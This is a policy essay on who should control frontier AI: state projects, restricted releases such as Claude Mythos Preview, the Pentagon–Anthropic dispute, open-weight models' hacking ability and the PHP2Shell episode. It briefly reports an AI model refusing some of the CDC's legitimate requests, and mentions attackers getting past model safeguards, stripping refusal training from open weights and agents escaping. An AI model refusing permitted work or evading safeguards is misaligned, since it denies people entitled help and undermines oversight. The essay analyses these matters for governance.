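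The proposals for civilian projects also leave room for military or security work. Brundage defines his project as civilian but says that military use is one of the things he is least sure about. He might allow defensive military work and share the results widely, so that no country gains an advantage in attack. He would also consider having the National Security Agency test the project's defences, though he worries that the security services could take over the project. Juijn and colleagues include cyber defence and intelligence gathering among their project's tasks, and cite DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as an example to learn from. Abecassis and colleagues say their partnership would strengthen its members' military capabilities.

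A shared project could still restrain armies in a way that publishing models cannot. If it kept the weights and let members use the models only through its own computers, it could refuse any member's request to attack a power grid. Members' armed forces would dislike this arrangement because the project's staff could see what they were doing. The armed forces would probably demand their own copies, and a partnership founded to free its members from dependence on foreign AI might struggle to refuse. The rules on copies would therefore be a better guide to how civilian the project was than its name or founding statement.

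Membership matters just as much for peace. The European and bridge-power plans leave out both the United States and China, at least at first, so they would add a competitor instead of combining the efforts of the two countries that fear each other most. Brundage's version could in principle include both. Its top-level security would make cyber sabotage much harder, so an excluded rival would have few options besides the physical attacks that *Against racing to AGI* warns about. A member with a vote and guaranteed access would have less reason to attack. But Brundage concedes that trust between the United States and China is very low or nonexistent.

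## Why do some want the strongest AI under state control or restricted access?

A shared project would need trust that the United States and China don't have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concludes from that distrust that the American government should take charge. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, so the government will not leave a start-up to develop it. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

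Aschenbrenner calls state control mainly a forecast, but he also thinks it is the least bad option. He argues that a private company cannot protect its models if Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. He also thinks a chief executive should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, whereas democracies have spent centuries building laws, courts and customs to restrain those who command armies. Finally, he argues that competing companies would struggle to slow down together after a worrying safety test, while a single project with a clear lead could wait.

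The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed the AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024 as the top of its 32 recommendations. It wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

Two years later, the United States has no such programme. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to apply AI to scientific research, though his order compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The Pentagon has mostly bought commercial models instead. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The department has since signed seven technology companies for work on classified systems, according to IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*.

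### Who would be in charge?

State control could mean officers running a laboratory, but most of the proposals are milder than that.

| Form of control | Who directs the work? | Who decides on access? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military command | Armed forces | Armed forces | The original Manhattan Project |
| Civilian government control | A civilian agency | Elected officials and the agency | Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style programme |
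| Allied public-private partnership | Companies under government contract | Governments for military uses, companies later for civilian ones | Aschenbrenner's project |
| Private development with restricted access | A company | The company, within the law | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

Aschenbrenner envisions something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. The leading AI laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the computers. He doesn't expect the army to employ the researchers directly, though he doesn't rule it out.

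He would also have an inner group of allied democracies pool their work, as Britain and the United States did on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the group would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dual-use applications.

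People can oppose open weights without supporting military control. Brundage, for example, proposes a civilian project with secret weights. Even Aschenbrenner wants developers to keep publishing models a couple of years behind the best, so that the benefits spread. He objects to publishing the newest ones because that would give China's government and terrorist groups the same weapons as everyone else.

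### Would a government protect the models better?

The risk of theft is the best reason for involving the state, because stolen model weights are as useful to a foreign army as published ones. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. This is an assessment rather than a record of documented thefts, but the laboratories would be an obvious target for any capable spy service.

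Governments can use intelligence files to vet staff and put armed guards around data centres, which companies can't easily do. Aschenbrenner would also have the researchers work in rooms built for handling secrets, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs.

But governments lose secrets too, as the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management showed. *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that a national project would be hard to secure. A government could help guard a private laboratory without directing its research, much as police protect a bank without approving its loans. So the threat of theft supports state help with security much more clearly than state control.

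Protecting a model also becomes less valuable over time, because improving algorithms will let a rival train a similar one fairly soon without stealing anything.

### A model held back: Claude Mythos Preview

A company can restrict access without a government project. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, and on 7 April it announced Project Glasswing to use the model for defensive cyber security work.

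Anthropic itself chose the recipients, selecting organisations that would use the model to secure software. It had briefed senior American officials beforehand and later gave government partners access, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to a paraphrase that IBTimes UK reproduced, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the choice as a balance between leaving defenders weak by including too few recipients and increasing misuse by including too many.

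The balance is difficult because the risk of misuse rises with each added recipient. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 2 percent chance of letting someone misuse the model, independently of the others. With 10 recipients, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. With 50, it is about 64 percent. The consequences also vary a great deal. If the model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot recall weights once they are stolen.

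Was the restriction justified? Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published in June, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. This supports Anthropic's caution more than its programme. Exploiting flaws is the skill that attackers most want, whereas Glasswing's recipients mainly needed help with finding and fixing them. (A working exploit does help a defender to decide which repair is urgent.)

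On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use such a model to restricting what they could use it for. This gives far more defenders access but relies on software to recognise attackers. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had already got past safeguards of this kind.

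Nine weeks gives a hospital little time to install fixes, and a seven-month lead over the trend would have run out by about November anyway. A company that holds a model back for longer loses sales to its rivals. A government project would not face that pressure, which is a fair argument for such a project if the model is dangerous enough.

Governments outside the programme would benefit whenever a recipient repaired software that their own hospitals and ministries used. But they had reason to be uneasy, because they had no say in which software came first, and products made only for their home markets could easily be missed. China had a further reason, since the court order cites news reports from April that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy Mythos. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt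 that a model too dangerous for the public was being used only for defence.

### Rivals that will not hold back

Without a treaty, a country that restrains itself may become weaker. Supporters of state control want the United States to build the strongest systems first and use its lead to discourage attacks. Aschenbrenner would also use that lead to stop hostile states and terrorists from building their own.

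Cyber weapons, however, are poor deterrents, because a state cannot demonstrate one without helping its enemies defend against it. A lead in AI is more useful for finding flaws in a country's own networks before an enemy does. Private companies own many of those networks, so the state would have to share the model with many of them, which is difficult for a project that puts secrecy first.

American companies also took the lead in AI without a government project, so anyone who wants to replace them has to show that a state project would keep that lead better. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the doubts about a state project. The committee that began America's atomic work, for example, made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000 and later spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was possible.

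### Who sets the limits when an army buys a model?

Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule led to the most important dispute so far over military control of a private model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means using weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

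In the autumn the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to wage autonomous war, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

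Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Officials had warned of hidden "backdoors", but in court they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin set aside the designation under the first law and blocked the wider ban, but said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

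On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk without a bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it. The judges answered that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training.

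On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin was also unresolved in October. For now the second designation stands, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

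### Elected governments or companies?

The Pentagon's supporters see this as a question of democracy, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline military business, but may not become embedded in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

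Anthropic accepts that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. The two sides disagree about whether selling a product with conditions attached amounts to making those decisions. That depends partly on the alternatives. According to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Claude was in February the only frontier system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, so losing it would have hurt the Pentagon. A buyer with seven other suppliers can go elsewhere. Wildeford calls the Pentagon's principle legitimate and its strategy terrible, and the evidence in Lin's order supports him on the strategy. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, the official who had written the case against it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

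A company can also limit a government without meaning to. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court record contains no evidence of malice. But a refusal during an epidemic or a battle could do harm before anyone corrected the model, so an army has good reason to test a model thoroughly and to want a say in how the developer trains it.

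None of this restrained cyberattacks, because Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed "offensive cyber operations" before the dispute began, and neither of its two remaining limits covers them. The limits were also only contractual. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the military's requests. This case gives little support to the hope that private developers will keep AI out of cyber warfare.

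"Any lawful use" does not provide the missing limits either, because international law leaves much of peacetime hacking unregulated. Congress could pass a narrower rule, such as a ban on letting an AI agent enter foreign power grids without a named officer's approval. That would meet Thayer's demand that elected officials set the terms, and it would bind every supplier equally, but it would restrain only the United States.

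### What closed control could hide

Elected officials can't supervise an AI project they don't know about. Because Congress was largely kept out of the Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner recommends the opposite for AI, with Senate confirmation of the project's leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government project keep checking whether it can control systems more intelligent than people, and that it keep open the option of turning back. These rules are sensible, but if the project were secret, only insiders would know whether it followed them.

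The Anthropic dispute became public because a private company could sue. Its lawsuit revealed the Pentagon's four-page justification and the friendly email that undercut it. Staff at a classified laboratory who objected to an order would have far fewer ways to expose it. Failures might also stay hidden. Hugging Face disclosed its July break-in within days, but a military target might have kept a similar one secret.

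State control also lets officials use access as a reward. In her dissent from the Washington ruling, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Officials can also loosen the rules for political reasons. In April, less than two months after Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic, White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, describes an administration still divided over the company in September.

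Private gatekeepers can have favourites too. Anthropic could have left a competitor out of Glasswing, or a country it disliked. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the problem whether a company or the state controls access. It would be easier to require these of a company, since a security agency can classify its reasons.

Foreign governments would know the least about a closed project. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival may try to sabotage such a project if it sees it pulling ahead, and the rival will probably assume the worst about whatever it can't see. Under Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain, other countries would give up superintelligence in return for a promise that his project will not attack them. But unless the project let inspectors in, security tight enough to keep out those countries' spies would also deprive them of the main evidence that it was keeping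 its promise.

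## Would open release help or hinder an agreement?

Foreign governments have to guess how strong a closed project's models are. Publishing a model's weights removes some of that uncertainty, because any government can download the model and test it. Any army or criminal group can also download it and use it without permission. "Open" has several meanings in this debate, but open weights matter most here because they change what an agreement could control.

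### What does one more release add?

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the harm its release adds to what attackers can already do with closed models and ordinary hacking tools. Attacks that would have happened without the published model don't count toward this risk, even if someone used the model to carry them out. A fair estimate would also subtract the harm from attacks that defenders prevent with the model.

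The effect of open release depends on the attacker. An army with its own frontier model gains little from a weaker public one, while a militia that no AI company would serve may gain a lot. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign was already using Claude, a capable closed model, so an open model might not have made the group more skilful. But Anthropic could watch what the group did with Claude, whereas no supplier would have been watching if the group had run a model on its own computers.

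Marginal risk also depends on what other developers do. Suppose a published model would let attackers do an extra $10 million of damage a month, but a rival will publish an equally good one three months later anyway. The first release then adds only $30 million of damage, the amount done before the rival's release. Every developer can truthfully make the same argument about its own release. Yet if all of them waited an extra year, they would prevent $120 million of damage. A joint rule on the timing of releases could therefore prevent much more damage than one company's restraint.

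### How far behind are open models?

If open models were years behind closed ones, publishing them would add little to the abilities of attackers who could already use closed models, and defenders would have years to prepare. Several groups have measured the gap by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on indexes that combine many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines a single Chinese model, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

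| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, on average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
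| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag on private benchmarks may be more accurate.

AISI found the shorter gap on 70 separate hacking tasks and the longer one on its cyber ranges, which it treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. From internal tests in 2025, AISI had estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months. It warns that open models may not repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they do, and the lag stays at four to seven months, then between March and June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good as the ones that beat AISI's hardest range in November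 2026.

Safeguards on open models won't make up for a short lag. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing a model permanently ends all of these options. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests of open models. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

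Open models are also cheap. A long attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, although V4-Pro got less far. The saving would matter more to a criminal trying thousands of targets than to an army.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An open model suits this work because the victim can run it privately. The records of a break-in may contain passwords and customers' data, which few companies would want to send to an outside supplier during an attack. The network equipment company Cisco has also released open models, called Antares,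 for finding vulnerabilities in code.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His main reason is that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

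An experiment by Epoch AI supports his point about speed. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six releases, and with its help they made working exploits that needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could shorten the time attackers have by releasing updates faster, but getting every user to install them is harder.

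There is less evidence about real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model, because an agent's software can be open source while its model is closed.

### The race to repair PHP

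In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, became a large, unplanned test of whether defenders could repair software before attackers used AI to exploit it. The flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server. Security researchers found them using OpenAI and Google models. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did.

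*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the plan was to announce the flaws and the fixes together, but details leaked a day early. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. By then somebody had been trying to use the flaws for four days, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

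Irei (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that organisations around the world rushed to respond. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks had gone offline. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by then, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked.

Four days later there was still no known mass exploitation. One monitoring network had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The researcher Adel Karimi had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers he had made easy to attack.

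Defenders had a head start because they had found the flaws first, and it also helped that the flaws were hard to exploit. Experts quoted by Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, said most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Trail of Bits said it had one that worked on ordinary servers, but it didn't release it. If that is right, its decision may have spared many websites. This is some support for restricting dangerous tools, though the tool in this case was an exploit and not a model.

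Finding flaws may not have been the hardest part either. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. Better AI would have helped only if it had convinced them the bug was urgent or made it easier to fix.

After the calm of 26 October, a suspected China-linked attacker used AI to help exploit the flaws and took full control of 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Corvin (2026) seems to describe the same breach in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, but reports 24 compromised firewalls. In *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) reports that another flaw, which reopened a similar route into servers, needed repair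 in November.

The PHP case alone can't show whether AI generally favours defence. WordPress, the software behind many websites, released emergency fixes for a critical flaw on 17 July, but attackers were exploiting it worldwide by 19 August, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* (2026). The PHP case is even weaker evidence about open weights. The researchers who found the flaws used models from two companies whose best systems are closed, and there is no good public count of which models the attackers used. Nobody can test whether there would have been fewer attacks in October without open models.

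### What publication does to each kind of rule

For the question of open release, the treaty proposals fall into three groups. Possession rules limit who may have a model. Access rules limit who may use it, or for what. Conduct rules limit what a state may do to other people's networks, whatever tools it has.

| Kind of rule | Example | If the model is closed | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
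| Possession | No militia may have a model above a set level of hacking skill | The developer can guard its copies, and inspectors might be able to track them | Anyone can have a copy, and nobody can recall them |
| Access | Only approved defenders may use the model to write exploits | The developer can check customers, refuse requests and close accounts | Users can run the model themselves and remove its safeguards |
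| Conduct | No state may damage a foreign power grid | The ban applies, and the developer's records may help to identify an attacker | The ban still applies, but there may be no developer's records |

Publishing a model defeats the first two rules only for that model. Governments could still restrict the next one, for instance with a compute threshold. A company that offers a published model as an online service could still refuse dangerous requests, but a customer it turned away could run the model elsewhere.

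Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year, so limiting the supply of chips wouldn't restore much control. A rule on who may possess a model therefore has to take effect before the model is published. If the best open models are six months behind the best closed ones, a perfect rule for closed models would keep a given level of hacking skill away from militias for about six months.

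Publishing a model's weights would not make the ban on damaging power grids less clear, since a state breaks it by causing the damage. But it may make violations harder to prove. If only four governments had a model capable of the attack, investigators could start with four suspects. Once the weights are public, they have to consider criminals and many more states, and a guilty government can plausibly blame any of them. Investigators would also lose company records, but mainly for attackers who would otherwise have been a company's customers, because an army that runs its own secret model leaves no such records in either case.

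### The case that openness helps

A published model is unusually easy to verify. AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 without needing China's permission or an inspection treaty, and found its hacking skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, at least on AISI's separate tasks. For such a model, the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe largely disappears, because the developer has already revealed the model.

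Keeping models closed can make an agreement harder to reach. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately fear the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. If they could test the model, they would at least know what their networks had to withstand, and they could use it to look for flaws. They would then have less reason to assume the worst when deciding whether to accept limits.

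Open release might also reduce what the strongest country would give up in an agreement. Goldsmith's argument that the leader would have to make the deepest concessions has less force if everyone has similar tools. Countries that could never build a frontier model could also defend themselves without depending on an American or Chinese supplier, which might make them more willing to join an agreement that those two powers had designed.

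Some of these benefits don't require open weights. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) notes that research on making models perform better is largely separate from research on making them safer. Rivals could share tests, incident reports and methods for building safeguards, and jointly test one another's systems, without giving away the models. This works less well in cyber security than in other fields, because developers can use a test of whether a model can break into a network to measure their progress towards that skill. But a shared test is much less useful to an attacker than a working model.

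### The case that openness hinders

A few AI companies could currently do much of the work of implementing a rule on possession or access. A government can order them to check their customers, keep logs and report agents that escape, but it can't usefully give the same order to everyone who has downloaded an openly released model.

A single developer can also undo the restraint of all the others by publishing the weights of an equally capable model. An agreement on release would therefore have to include China, because Chinese developers made the open models that lead the tests above. American policy has hardly begun to address open release. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it doesn't yet cover open ones.

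Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is a small reason for optimism. In August, the company first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios, and delayed publishing the weights while it worked on safety, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. The delay was only a couple of months, but it suggests that American and Chinese developers might agree to a common waiting period that gives defenders the model first.

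Enforcing rules this way would add to the concentration of power that worries Konwinski. A government that relies on a company to enforce a treaty will probably be reluctant to see that company lose its position.

The argument about suppliers is also weaker for armies than for criminals, since a government can train its own model or buy one on terms that allow cyberattacks, as the Pentagon did. Keeping weights secret would do little to stop the United States or China from attacking a power grid. It could do more to keep a militia from getting the same ability and launching an attack that one of the two countries wrongly blames on the other.

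### What a published model can't reveal

Publishing a model does not reveal what secret military versions of it can do. An army can download the weights, train the model further on its own records of past intrusions, and connect it to a private collection of exploits. Foreign testers would see only the public version, so they would learn the minimum the army could do but not the maximum, which is what worries them.

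A government could publish a good model to look open while keeping a better one for its cyber forces. The release would then falsely reassure other countries. To rule this out, those countries would need the inspections that armies resist. The public weights would help only a little, by giving inspectors something to compare the secret model with.

The case for openness is weakest where an agreement between major powers most needs openness. Open release could help governments agree on what current models can do and help poorer countries defend themselves. It would seriously hinder any agreement meant to keep capable agents away from militias and criminals. For a ban on damaging power grids, open release matters mainly because it increases the number of possible suspects in an attack.

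### What data would decide between the two cases?

The most useful figure would be the share of successful attacks that depended on an open model. To measure it, investigators would have to record which model the attackers used, if they could find out, and whether a closed model or an ordinary tool would have worked as well. Release would add little risk if attackers usually had a good substitute. The added risk would be high if many attackers had turned to open models after AI companies banned them from closed ones, and that pattern would also show that the bans work.

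Researchers could also compare how quickly attackers and defenders use the same model. After each major model release, they could measure how long it takes an attacker to turn a new fix into a reliable exploit, and how long hospitals, power companies and small businesses take to install the fix. Averages would hide the organizations that install it slowly, and an attacker needs only those. To test the benefit to defenders fairly, researchers could give some software maintainers an open model and others a closed one, then count the flaws each group repaired.

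Evidence about diplomacy is scarcer. Governments could show that openness helps by citing their tests of a rival's published model when they accept a limit, or by letting the rival compare that model with one they had kept secret. A waiting period for releases would test whether openness hinders an agreement. If developers in both countries observed it and militias and criminals carried out fewer attacks than after earlier releases, that would be good evidence that control over a few suppliers is worth preserving. But if other developers published equally capable models during the wait, a rule enforced through those suppliers would achieve little.
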